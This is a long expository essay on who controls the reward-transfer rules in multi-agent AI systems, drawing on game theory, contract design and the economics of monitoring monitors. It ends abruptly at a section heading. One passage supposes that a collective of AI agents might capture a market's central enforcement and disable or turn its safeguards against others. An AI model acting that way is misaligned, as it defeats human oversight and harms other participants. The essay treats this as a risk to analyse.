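# Who controls the incentive layer in multi-agent systems of AI agents

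## What the incentive layer is and which powers it contains

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that share an environment and choose their own actions. Some agents are simple learners in a simulated world, while others run on large language models and buy, negotiate or write code for people and companies. Each agent acts to increase a number called its reward, such as points in a simulation or money or credit in a market. Agents with different owners often have conflicting rewards. Even when every agent in a group pursues its own reward competently, the result can be poor for everyone.

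The incentive layer is the set of rules and mechanisms that add to, subtract from or transfer the rewards agents get from their task. A marketplace's fees, refunds and penalties are an incentive layer for its traders. The layer leaves every agent free to choose its actions and influences them only by changing their rewards. If agents follow those rewards closely, whoever controls the layer controls much of what the group does.

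### A social dilemma and a transfer that resolves it

Most incentive layers address social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose when all do so. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies one in a simulated world called Cleanup. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so each agent does best to eat and leave the cleaning to others. As a result, nobody cleans and the apples stop growing.

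The Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple example of this, with two players who each choose once between cooperating and defecting. The table shows the payoffs that Christoffersen and colleagues use, first without and then with a rule that any player who defects gives 1.5 of reward to the other. The first player's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Outcome | Original game | With the 1.5 rule |
|---|---|---|
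| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

In the original game, a player facing a cooperator gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Facing a defector, it gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, which makes it the dominant action. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet it produces the lowest welfare, the sum of all agents' rewards, at −4, compared with −2 when both cooperate.

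*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) separates two motives for defecting. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is the loss from being exploited by a defector. In this game, each is worth 1.

Under the 1.5 rule, cooperating against a cooperator yields −1 and defecting yields −1.5. Against a defector, cooperating yields −1.5 and defecting −2. Cooperation is now the dominant action, as it would be with any payment above 1. The rule creates no reward, since the two payoffs in every row have the same sum as before. Once both players cooperate, the threat of the payment is enough to keep them cooperating, and no payment is made.

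### Who decides on the transfer

The arithmetic would be the same if a planner had imposed the rule. A planner is a central party, human or learned, that sets rewards or taxes for all agents in pursuit of an objective. Baumann and colleagues built one as an additional agent that observes what the players do, then hands out rewards and punishments to try to maximize total reward. In some of their experiments the planner is "revenue-neutral", meaning it can redistribute reward among the players but not add or remove any. Taking 1.5 from a lone defector and giving it to the cooperator is revenue-neutral in this sense. They compare the planner to the police and the judicial system, which also act on people without first getting their agreement.

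The two players could instead have agreed to the rule by contract. A contract is a binding transfer of reward that depends on what the agents do and applies only if they accept it. In the scheme of Christoffersen and colleagues, one agent, the proposer, offers a contract, and if any agent refuses, they all play the original game. Self-interested players have a reason to accept the 1.5 rule, because refusing it leads to −2 each and accepting it leads to −1 each. They can still defect afterwards, but the simulation then adjusts their rewards, so they cannot breach the contract.

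The payoffs and resulting behaviour are the same in both cases, but the players can block the contract and cannot block the planner.

Commercial systems divide along similar lines. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes "federated governance", in which several organisations send agents into a shared environment under common rules. Either the participants agree on those rules, or a single mediating party sets the terms of participation. A buyer's agent that negotiates with a supplier under a standing agreement is an example of the first arrangement, and pricing agents that compete on Amazon's marketplace are an example of the second. The marketplace falls between the planner and the contract, since a seller can refuse to join but cannot refuse one rule and keep the others. How much the ability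 to refuse protects a seller depends on whether it can sell elsewhere.

Gifting is a third way to move reward. One agent voluntarily transfers some reward to another, with no binding condition attached. Lupu and Precup (2020) brought this idea to learning agents in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Gifting is weaker than the 1.5 rule because gifts that reduce the giver's reward by as much as they raise the receiver's add no new pure-strategy equilibria to a game played once, as Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) proved in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*.

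### The five powers

"Who controls the incentive layer" is too coarse a question for most real schemes, because control comes in parts that different parties can hold. Five powers matter:

- choosing the objective
- writing the terms
- judging what happened
- moving the reward
- changing the rules, or replacing whoever holds the other powers

The objective is the quantity the scheme is meant to maximise, usually total reward. Whoever chooses it also determines which games count as social dilemmas. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) points to an alternative from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed maximising the welfare of the worst-off. Under the paper's definition, a game is a social dilemma only if each act of cooperation raises the group's welfare whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails that test under Rawls's measure,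 because a player who cooperates with a defector lowers the worst payoff from −2 to −3.

Writing the terms turns an objective into rules about who pays whom, how much and for what. Economists split such a design into a decision rule, which limits or selects what can happen, and a transfer rule, which attaches payments and penalties. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) sets out this split for AI systems. The 1.5 rule is purely a transfer rule and forbids nothing.

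Judging an agent's behavior is trivial in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the actions are visible, while in Cleanup somebody has to count the waste. Open-ended work, such as research that one agent buys from another, can't be judged by counting, and a smart contract (a program, usually on a blockchain, that executes when preset conditions hold) can't assess its quality. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a proposal for regulated markets of AI agents, therefore adds an AI judge that receives the work and the terms and returns a pass or a fail, which the contract then acts on. Such judges would need protection against manipulation and would have to come from independent bodies. Careful terms can also reduce how much has to be judged. Willis and colleagues have agents sign over fixed shares of their future reward, so the enforcer has to know what each agent earned but doesn't have to decide whether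 an action was a defection.

Moving the reward means carrying out the payment or penalty. The party that judges often does this as well, and the word "enforcer" covers both jobs, but they can be separate, as the AI judge and the payment program show. The power to change the rules can outweigh the other powers over time, even though nobody uses it in an ordinary round of play. For example, a party that never judges a case but can dismiss the judge has a strong influence on the verdicts.

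The table shows where the powers usually lie under each arrangement.

| Power | Planner | Contract | Gifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | Whoever builds or instructs the planner | Each agent, for itself | Each agent, for itself |
| Writing the terms | The planner | The proposer, subject to the others' refusal | The giver, within limits the designer sets |
| Judging what happened | The planner | The enforcer | The giver |
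| Moving the reward | The planner | The enforcer | The environment, when the giver chooses to give |
| Changing the rules or the holders | The planner's owner | The designer of the contract system | The designer of the environment |

Any of these holders may be a person, a company or another AI agent. Under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions and runs the infrastructure, so a single company can hold all five powers. Rauba and colleagues observe that the designer of the rules may be the human who builds the system or a "higher-order agent" within it. An AI supervisor often has to judge the agents below it by what they choose to report, because it doesn't see all their inputs and intermediate steps and can process only a limited amount of text at once.

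### What the designer keeps

Researchers call the contracts and gifts in the bottom row of the table decentralised. Wang and colleagues contrast gifting with methods that assume a central supervisor who can force agents to care about the group. The label is fair in that a gifting scheme has no such supervisor, but the scheme still has a designer.

Lupu and Precup write that gifting "must be actuated by the environment", which may restrict the range or value of gifts. This leaves much of the control to the environment's designer. In their experiment, ten agents gathered apples, and each could send a gift worth 1, which the environment split equally among all agents within range of a beam. An agent could decide when to give and where to point the beam, but not how much to give or how to divide it. The researchers also decided where the gifts came from. In one version, the giver lost what it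 gave. In another, each agent started with a budget of 40 that it could only give away, and in a third, the budget grew by 1 for every two apples the agent collected. Both budget versions added new reward to the system.

Contracts leave the designer at least as much power. Christoffersen and colleagues designed theirs by hand. In Cleanup, a contract is one number between 0 and 0.2, which sets how much an agent is paid for each piece of waste it removes. The other agents split the payment evenly. A proposer can pick the number but cannot propose, say, that the agents take turns at the river. The designer also decides which agent gets to propose. The paper concludes that designers who care about fairness must limit the size of transfers, which may reduce welfare. This returns part of the choice of objective to the designer.

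*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) is a much more ambitious attempt to divide the powers, but it still reserves some of them. It describes an economy on a public blockchain in which agents vote on rules and turn them into smart contracts, software executes those contracts, and humans adjudicate. The agents set budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds. Humans set the minimum stakes, the quorum for votes and the thresholds for freezing an agent's activity, and they write a layer of foundational contracts that no agent can alter. Agents therefore control the work but not "the rules under which they are evaluated". Ruan and Zhang reserve these powers for humans because their main fear is a society of agents that no human can inspect or hold to account. The system also supplies the clerk agents that coordinate debate and translate what the agents have agreed into code. The clerks cannot vote,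 but translating the rules gives them some influence over the result, and Ruan and Zhang leave the election of clerks to future work.

### Concentrated power and single points of failure

People who distrust a central planner or enforcer may be worried about concentrated power or a single point of failure. Power is concentrated when one party holds several of the five powers with no effective check on their use. The centre still works in that case, but it serves the wrong party. A single point of failure is a component whose error, capture or outage disables the whole scheme.

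A small change to the Prisoner's Dilemma example shows how a planner with concentrated power could favor one player. Suppose the planner keeps the 1.5 rule but also transfers 0.4 from the second player to the first in every round, regardless of their actions. This flat levy does not change which action is best, so both players continue to cooperate and welfare remains −2. But the first player now receives −0.6 and the second −1.4, and an auditor who tracked only cooperation and total reward would find nothing wrong. The planner could also raise the levy above 1, leaving the second player worse off than the −2 it would receive without a planner. A contract would prevent this because the second player could refuse it, but would still allow a levy just under 1, which would give the proposer almost all the gain from cooperation.

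Whether a skewed split matters depends on who owns the agents. Christoffersen and colleagues give the example of a robot fleet that has to coordinate on locations, where it makes no difference which robot collects the reward. When the agents act for different people, the levy transfers money from one person to another.

A fair rule can still fail if the enforcer is unreliable. If the enforcer goes offline, the original payoffs return and both players defect. A partial failure can be enough. If the enforcer collects the 1.5 only with probability *p*, the expected payment is 1.5*p*, and for players who go by average payoffs, cooperation stays dominant only while that exceeds 1. Cooperation therefore stops being dominant for them when the enforcer misses more than a third of defections, even if nobody has abused any power.

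Outages and abuse of power also need different remedies. A backup server run by the same company protects against an outage but does not reduce the company's power. Requiring a second party to approve every penalty limits abuse but adds another component that can stall. Spreading control widely does not solve the problem either. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power among states, companies and AI systems, attributes "brittle single points of failure" to over-centralisation but also holds that distributed systems cope poorly with systemic shocks.

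Control over a system is also different from activity within it. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) calls a system "centralized" when a small group of agents governs it and "concentrated" when a small group performs the actions. A market with thousands of active agents and one enforcer is centralized but not concentrated, and the number of participants is no evidence that anyone can check the enforcer.

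*Distributional AGI Safety* accepts that a market of agents needs some central enforcement, and considers what would happen if powerful people, or a collective of the agents themselves, took it over. They might disable or bypass the safeguards, and the central enforcement would fail. They might also turn the safeguards against the other participants. The enforcer would then still judge cases and move rewards as reliably as before, but on behalf of whoever had captured it.

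## Economic theory on who disciplines the enforcer

Economists began to study the enforcer's own incentives in the 1970s, when they asked why firms have bosses. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, Armen Alchian and Demsetz (1972) start from team production, where people make something together and nobody can tell from the result how much each contributed. Their example is two men lifting cargo into a truck. Each can leave more of the weight to the other, so the team gains from having someone who watches and adjusts pay to effort. But watching is also work, and the monitor can slack as easily as the men, so Alchian and Demsetz ask who will monitor the monitor.

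Alchian and Demsetz would give the monitor whatever remains after the workers have received their agreed pay, so that a monitor who slacks loses money. The monitor also needs the right to observe the workers, contract with each of them, change who is on the team and sell the position. As the firm's owner, the monitor writes the terms, judges the work, moves the reward and replaces members, which covers most of the five powers. Alchian and Demsetz did not see this as a problem, because they held that a boss has no more power over a worker than a customer has over a grocer, since each can only end the relationship and deal with someone else. In their account, workers are protected from abuse by being able to leave. They need that protection because a monitor who keeps the remainder is rewarded for diligence but not for honesty, and gains by understating what a worker did.

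*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) applies the monitor problem to AI. In its model, a system designer cannot see what each worker agent does and employs a supervisor agent to measure it. The supervisor's measurements improve with effort, but it is self-interested and prefers to make less effort, so the designer has to reward it as well as the workers. Supervision can strengthen the workers' incentives, but it brings "a second layer of incentive frictions". Nothing in the model disciplines the designer, who sets the rewards for both the supervisor and the workers.

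### An outsider who profits from failure

Bengt Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, asked whether a team could manage without a monitor if pay depended only on total output. Suppose two agents can each add 10 to output at a personal cost of 6. If both work, output is 20 and welfare is 8 after costs. If they split the output equally, each agent gains only 5 from its own work, which is less than the cost of 6, so both shirk.

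No other way of sharing the output solves this. Suppose both agents work and then one stops, which cuts output from 20 to 10. To deter this, that agent's pay must fall by at least 6. Nobody knows which agent stopped, so both agents' pay must fall by at least 6, or 12 in total. But if the team shares out exactly what it produces, total pay falls by only 10.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmström's paper, proves the general case. In the two-agent example, an equal split would work if effort cost less than 5. But when agents can vary their effort continuously, as Border assumes, no sharing rule can produce the efficient result. At the efficient level, the last unit of effort costs as much as it produces, so deterring every member of a team of *n* from slacking would require total pay to fall *n* times as fast as output.

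Holmström's solution is to let someone outside the team take the output when it misses a target. In the example, the agents split the 20 if they reach it and get nothing otherwise. An agent whose partner works can now earn 10 at a cost of 6, for a net 4, or shirk and get nothing. Each agent therefore has a reason to work, but only if it expects the other to work. The outsider does not need to know who shirked. The 1.5 rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma kept all the reward between the players, but it needed an enforcer who could identify the defector.

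Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) pointed out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* that the outsider has an incentive problem too. The outsider gets nothing when both agents work and 10 when one of them shirks, so it can profit by bribing an agent to shirk. The table shows the payoffs, net of the cost of effort, if it offers the first agent a bribe of 5.

| Situation | Output | First agent | Second agent | Outsider |
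|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, both work | 20 | 4 | 4 | none |
| Equal split, first agent shirks | 10 | 5 | −1 | none |
| Outsider's rule, both work | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Outsider's rule, first agent shirks | 10 | 0 | −6 | 10 |
| Outsider's rule, first agent takes a bribe of 5 | 10 | 5 | −6 | 5 |

The bribe leaves the first agent and the outsider better off, but the second agent loses 6 and welfare falls from 8 to 4. The outsider applies the rule exactly as written, so an audit of its rulings would find no error. An agent that expects its partner to take a bribe has no reason to work, so the scheme can collapse before anyone pays one. Eswaran and Kotwal offer this problem as a reason why firms rely much more on active monitoring than on schemes like Holmström's, even though such schemes would save the cost of supervision.

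Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, showed when such cheating is possible and designed a payment to the principal (here, the outsider) that removes the incentive to cheat. In the example above, a bonus for success would not be enough. After a bribe, the outsider and the bribed agent have 10 to divide between them. If both agents work and the outsider takes a bonus from the 20, they have 4 plus half the bonus. The bonus would have to reach 12 to remove the incentive, but the surplus is only 8.

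Limiting what the outsider can keep does prevent the bribe. If it may keep 4 of the output when the target is missed and must destroy the other 6, it cannot offer an agent more than the 4 the agent earns by working. Destroying reward is easy in a simulation, where the designer withholds it, and a payment program can do the same with tokens. Companies would find it harder to commit to this, because after a missed target they would all prefer to divide the 6. The limit also works only if someone other than the outsider measures the output. Otherwise the outsider can report 19 instead of 20 and deny the agents their pay without bribing anyone.

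Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmström's result does not generally hold for agents who would give up some average reward to avoid a gamble. For such agents, he examined a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them after a poor result. The whole output stays inside the team, so no outsider is needed to collect the penalties. If a lottery picks the agent that escapes, the gamble itself deters them. Agents trained to maximise average reward would be indifferent to the gamble, so this contract would not deter them in the two-agent example.

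### Guardians and auctioneers who break their own rules

Leonid Hurwicz, a founder of mechanism design (the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a chosen result), took up the general problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He observed that real players can make illegal moves, which designers usually leave out of their models, and that the officials who are supposed to punish them can do the same. A design therefore works only if people still want to follow the rules when they could break them. A second guardian appointed to watch the first would also need watching. The chain of guardians must either end with someone who has their own reasons to enforce the rules or form a loop in which the guardians watch one another.

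In *Credible Auctions*, Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li (2020) studied a case where the person running the mechanism breaks the rules. In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders can safely bid what the item is worth to them, because a winner's own bid doesn't set the price. Suppose the bids are 10 and 6. The winner should pay 6, but if only the auctioneer sees the bids, he can claim the other bid was 9 and charge 9. The winner can't detect this, because a real bid of 9 would have led to the same price.

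Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot profit by breaking the rules in a way that no individual bidder could detect. A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer cannot raise the price by lying about the other bids. But bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid. An open auction with rising bids can be credible and safe for truthful bidders, though it needs many rounds of communication. Under Akbarpour and Li's assumptions, no auction that maximises the seller's revenue can be credible, safe for truthful bidders and completed in a single round of sealed bids.

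A planner that collects private reports from agents and announces their taxes is in a similar position to the second-price auctioneer. Each agent sees only its own report and bill, and an honest calculation could have produced many different bills. A shared record is a log of signed actions that every party holds and checks for itself. It would expose the invented bid of 9, because it would contain the rival's signed bid of 6, but it would not reveal that an auctioneer had arranged for an accomplice to sign a real bid of 9.

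### Why one permanent manager can be optimal

*Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations* (Ferreira and Li, 2024, revised June 2026) asks how a group should allocate the power to punish when it cannot call on an outsider. The paper calls such a group autonomous, meaning self-governing. In its central model, two identical players repeat the same round indefinitely and split all output equally. The numbers from Holmström's problem fit this model. Each player can shirk, work (adding 10 at a cost of 6) or overwork (adding 15 at a cost of 12). Overworking is wasteful because the extra effort costs 6 and produces 5.

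The power to punish takes the form of a "whip", which stands for the things managers control at their discretion, such as unpleasant tasks, bad shifts and perks. A rule that the group commits to in advance decides who holds it. Each round then has three stages:

1. The holder, or manager, tells both players what to do, and either player can leave at no cost.
2. Both players choose their effort without seeing the other's choice.
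3. The manager sees what the subordinate did and can impose a loss larger than the value of a player's work. Leaving at this stage would cost the subordinate even more.

The output appears only after the third stage, and a player can then escape any later penalty by leaving. Ferreira and Li argue that a group therefore needs a manager's judgement and cannot simply automate the punishment.

Without a whip, players can punish shirking only by leaving. A player who shirks while the other works gets 5 once, and then the partnership ends. If both work, each gets 4 every round. Players can therefore cooperate without an enforcer if their discount factor, the value they place on the next round's reward relative to this round's, is at least 0.2. Ferreira and Li study less patient players. In this example, a manager helps only when the discount factor is between about 0.13 and 0.2. Below that range,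 nothing inside the group can make the players work.

Giving both players the power to punish each other does not solve the monitor problem, because each can retaliate. A player who has just been punished has nothing to lose by punishing back at once, so whoever punishes first must expect an equal punishment. Neither player punishes first, and the threat to do so is not credible. The same argument rules out any loop in a larger group, such as one in which the first member monitors the second, the second monitors the third and the third monitors the first. A chain of command without a loop still works, but it leaves at least one member whom nobody monitors.

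The group could still pass a single whip from player to player, but nobody can punish the manager who holds it, and she works only to keep the subordinate from leaving. If she shirks, she avoids a cost of 6 and her share falls by 5, so she gains 1 in the current round. At a discount factor of 0.15, that gain is worth more to her than the future of the partnership unless she expects an average of about 5.67 in later rounds. The two players can produce at most 8 between them, so they cannot both expect that much. The one who expects less will shirk whenever he holds the whip.

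The model's solution is to leave the whip with one player and let her order the other to overwork in some rounds, which raises her reward enough to keep her working. Ferreira and Li call this an abuse of power, but it is part of the arrangement that maximises welfare. The table applies their formulas to the example at a discount factor of 0.15 and shows the discounted average reward per round.

| Arrangement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Welfare |
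|---|---|---|---|
| No whip, or a coin toss for it in every round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 holds it in 90% of rounds, at random | 5.67 | 1.07 | 6.73 |
| Player 1 always holds it, same policy in every round | 5.67 | 1.67 | 7.33 |
| Player 1 always holds it, overwork comes later | 4.25 | 3.65 | 7.90 |
| Player 1 always holds it and always demands overwork | 6.50 | 0.50 | 7.00 |
| Honest outsider holds it | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

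Moving from the second row to the third makes Player 1's power permanent, and Player 2 gets the whole gain. Ferreira and Li call this the Paradox of Power. A manager with a secure and well-paid position has more to lose if the subordinate leaves, so the subordinate's threat to leave is more effective and the manager works more reliably.

The claim depends on how the players use the arrangement. For each allocation of the whip, Ferreira and Li select the equilibrium with the highest welfare, and they acknowledge that founders who design a group for their own benefit might choose differently. In the fifth row, the manager has the same permanent power and always demands overwork. The subordinate gets 0.5 and stays because leaving would bring him nothing. His right to leave guarantees him only slightly more than he could get elsewhere.

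The fourth row has higher welfare because the manager's extra reward comes later. Both players work at first, and from some random round onwards the subordinate overworks permanently. The manager works in the early rounds because she expects this. Ferreira and Li compare her to a populist dictator who seems benevolent until the regime matures. A trial period would therefore be poor evidence about such a manager, since she behaves well during it because she will be able to exploit her position later.

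Ferreira and Li summarise their results as a trilemma between autonomy, decentralization and efficiency. For players in the relevant range of patience, a self-governing group is efficient only if it gives the whip permanently to one member instead of spreading it around. To be efficient without putting any member above another, the group must give up autonomy and hand the whip to an outsider.

The outsider in the last row of the table receives nothing in any outcome, so it has no reason to take or offer bribes. Ferreira and Li then model corruption or incompetence by supposing that the outsider sometimes destroys the output. In the example, if this happens in more than 0.5% of rounds, the outsider produces less welfare than the best permanent manager. The subordinate prefers the outsider until the rate reaches 3.5%, because an outsider treats the two players equally. Whether to use an outside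 enforcer can therefore depend on who chooses the objective.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI agents

The assumption that no outsider can enforce anything is false for most AI agents today. A company that runs a team of agents can stop, retrain or replace any of them, including the supervisor, and a marketplace can expel a trader. The best candidates for true self-government are agents with different owners that deal with one another through programs on a public blockchain. Even there, Ferreira and Li report that organisations usually have a core team that acts as management. An outsider that can enforce rules isn't necessarily neutral. For example, a marketplace that keeps the deposits of agents that miss their targets has the same incentives as Eswaran and Kotwal's outsider.

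The fixed equal split fits even less well, because an incentive layer exists to move reward. Ferreira and Li relax this assumption in an extension, and the trilemma disappears in the running example. Suppose the manager receives 60% of the output. Her own work then brings her 6, which just covers its cost, so she is willing to work even with no future play. The subordinate nets 2 and works to avoid the whip. Welfare is the full 8, and the players can take turns as manager as long as whoever holds the whip gets the larger share.

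This solution is available however impatient the players are when twice the output of a player's work is at least three times its cost, as it is here (20 against 18). When work costs more, centralization regains an advantage, because a permanent manager can sustain full effort among players who are too impatient to sustain it under a rotating one. Ferreira and Li do not let the shares depend on the current round's effort or output, because they say this would assume the enforcement problem away. Automatic payment on results is realistic for tasks that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, so their model applies better to work that somebody has to judge.

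In the economic model, the subordinate's protection depends on free exit. *The Firm As A Subeconomy* (Holmström, 1999) describes ownership as the power to set the "rules of the game" inside a firm and treats the right to leave as a check on abuse of that power. Workers can use this right because their skills go with them. An AI agent doesn't own its model or its credentials, and its owner decides whether it leaves. That decision depends on what the owner would lose by moving, such as a trading history or access to customers. An operator can also replace a departing agent with a copy, whereas in the economic model a departure ends the partnership. If nobody can credibly leave, the manager has nothing to lose by shirking, and making her position more secure no longer helps the subordinate.

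With AI agents, the designer often sets how patient they are. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error on reward, uses an explicit discount factor, commonly 0.99 per time step. At that value, if a round lasts 100 steps, the next round is worth about 0.37 as much as the current one. This is enough for cooperation without an enforcer in the two-player example, but not with ten players and the same costs, where the threshold rises to 0.56. A designer could therefore move a group out of the range where the trilemma applies by changing only the discount factor. Greater patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee that the agents will learn to cooperate.

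The argument against giving several agents the power to punish assumes that a punished agent can retaliate immediately. Software could prevent this by suspending an agent's power to punish as soon as another agent accuses it, but a shirker would then gain by accusing its partner first. Requiring evidence would remove that advantage if someone reliable checked it, but that checker would be an outside enforcer.

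### Dispersed knowledge and what AI changes

All of these arguments concern the motives of whoever is in charge. Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" argues against central control even by a perfectly honest planner. Some economists thought a planning board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that the board could never gather the facts it needed, because much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shopkeeper knows about today's surplus stock or half-empty truck, but may be unable to explain all of it to anyone else. Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions.

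Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case. They model a headquarters and two local managers, such as those of two cafés in a chain. A manager who owns her shop and ovens can still use them if she breaks with headquarters, so she has a stronger reason to invest in learning what the neighbourhood likes. As long as that knowledge stays in her head, headquarters cannot use the shop properly without her, and welfare is higher when she owns the shop, which reproduces Hayek's conclusion.

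The result can reverse once AI turns local knowledge into data that headquarters can own. A central owner can then take account of one café when making decisions about the other. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that centralization is more efficient whenever *λ* > 1 + 3*α*, where *λ* is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort and *α* is the fraction of that value she could obtain on her own. If she could obtain a fifth of it, the condition holds when coordination raises the value by more than 60%. Centralization may also be more efficient when the condition fails.

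Hayek also argued that no single mind could process all the relevant facts even if it had them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this as a limit on how many local businesses headquarters can coordinate at once. With ten businesses and the same *α*, their condition requires a *λ* of about 2.5 if headquarters can coordinate five, and about 1.24 if it can coordinate all ten. AI raises that capacity, for example by reading far more of a company's records at once than any manager could.

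They cite Mrs. Fields Cookies as early evidence. In the 1980s, its headquarters used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. They also cite research showing that single-shop firms' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about a half to a third between 1977 and 2007. These cases support the idea that information technology moves decisions to the centre, but they predate modern AI, and the decline of single-shop firms had other causes.

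Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that favour local control. Rare situations leave little data to learn from, and a distant controller may react too slowly when milliseconds matter. A local agent with access to headquarters' information can make decisions it previously had to pass upwards. The law may also require data to be kept separate or a human to decide.

For AI agents, the strength of the knowledge argument depends largely on who owns them. A company can read the logs of every agent it runs, so it can easily collect what they know. Agents that work for competing companies have reasons to withhold or distort information even when it is easy to transmit, so a planner that sets their rewards still has to give them a reason to report honestly. Better information also does not make the planner honest, since the outsider in Eswaran and Kotwal's example knows the output exactly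 and still gains by paying an agent to shirk.

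## What theory says gifts and contracts can do without a planner

Without a planner, agents can try paying one another. Game theory has fairly exact results on how well this works, at least when all agents know each other's payoffs. Unconditional gifts change little once agents understand the game. Binding contracts can maximize a group's welfare, but only under certain rules about who may propose, refuse and enforce them.

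### Gifts and the stag hunt

Wang and colleagues study games played once, in which each agent chooses an action and a gift at the same time. An agent that gives *g* loses *g*, and the other agents share it equally. An agent's gift affects neither its task reward nor the gifts it receives, so whatever the others do, its total reward is exactly *g* higher if it takes the same action and gives nothing. Self-interested agents therefore give nothing in equilibrium, and the equilibria are those of the original game with every gift set to zero. The same argument rules out equilibria in which agents randomly give some of the time.

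Gifts therefore cannot produce cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. They can matter in a game with two equilibria, one better than the other, such as the stag hunt. In that game, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both hunt, and foraging for mushrooms, which is safe. The table shows one player's payoffs in the medium-risk version that Wang and colleagues use.

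| Player's choice | Other player hunts | Other player forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 2 | −6 |
| Forage | 1 | 1 |

The game has an equilibrium in which both players hunt and another in which both forage. If a player expects the other to hunt with probability *q*, the average payoff from hunting is 2*q* − 6(1 − *q*), which exceeds the foraging payoff of 1 only when *q* is above 7/8. If the payoff from hunting alone is −2 instead of −6, the threshold falls to 3/4, and if it is −10, the threshold rises to 11/12.

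Learning agents start with some mix of behaviour and adjust it, so their final behaviour depends on where they start. The starting points that lead to a given equilibrium form its basin of attraction. Wang and colleagues computed these basins for two agents that each adjust to raise their own expected reward. When the agents could give each other 10, more starting points led to joint hunting, and larger gifts generally widened that basin further. The agents stop giving as they learn, because giving never raises the giver's own reward.

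Wang and colleagues explain the effect as insurance, because a gift lowers the receiver's risk from hunting. Their equations for the one-shot game suggest a different cause. The gift arrives whatever the receiver does, so if the giver forages and gives 10, the receiver gets 4 by hunting and 11 by foraging. The gap of 7 would be the same without the gift.

The gifts instead affect how the agents learn. Giving loses an agent so much reward that its average falls, and both actions without a gift then tend to earn more than that average. This kind of learner reinforces an action more strongly the more often it already takes it, so an agent that hunts more than it forages shifts further towards hunting. Suppose both agents start by hunting without a gift 47.5% of the time and choose each of the other three combinations 17.5% of the time. They hunt in only 65% of rounds at first, yet they learn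 to hunt together, whereas two agents without gifts that start by hunting 80% of the time drift into foraging.

The benefit therefore depends on how the agents learn. Agents that worked out the game in advance would give nothing, and each would still need to be 7/8 sure that the other would hunt before hunting itself. Gifts can do more in repeated play, because an agent can base its next action on whether it has just received one. Wang and colleagues note that this can create new equilibria. A gift used this way is a payment for behaviour, which a contract makes explicit and binding.

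### A contract that any agent can refuse

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen et al., 2022) models contracts for games that unfold over many steps. At each step, the environment is in some state *s* and the agents take a combination of actions *a*. A contract gives each agent *i* a transfer *θᵢ*(*s*, *a*), which is negative if the agent has to pay, and the transfers always sum to zero. One agent proposes the contract before the game begins, and it applies throughout the game unless another agent vetoes it.

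The main theorem is that if the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole process, from proposal to play, maximises welfare. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's plan is its best choice from every point in the game onwards, which rules out threats it would not want to carry out.

The proof is short if the original game has only one equilibrium and the agents answer the proposal in turn. Let *W* be the highest welfare the group can reach, and let *vᵢ* be what agent *i* gets if somebody refuses.

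The proposer can write a contract that names the actions leading to *W* and fines any agent that departs from them. The fine goes to the other agents and exceeds anything the agent could gain by deviating, so everyone follows the plan. The proposer then adds fixed transfers that leave each of the others with slightly more than its *vᵢ*. They all accept because refusing would leave them worse off, and the proposer keeps almost all of *W* minus the sum of the others' *vᵢ*. It can always do this, so no equilibrium can give it less than that amount.

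No other agent can get less than its *vᵢ* in equilibrium either, since it can refuse. These minimums add up to *W*. Transfers sum to zero, so the agents together cannot receive more than *W*. Each agent therefore gets exactly its minimum, and total welfare is *W*.

Answering in turn matters when two or more agents have to respond. If they answered at the same time, two agents could each refuse a good contract because each expected the other to refuse it anyway.

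The proposer maximises welfare for the same reason that Alchian and Demsetz's monitor works hard: it keeps whatever remains after paying the others.

### The proposer takes the whole gain

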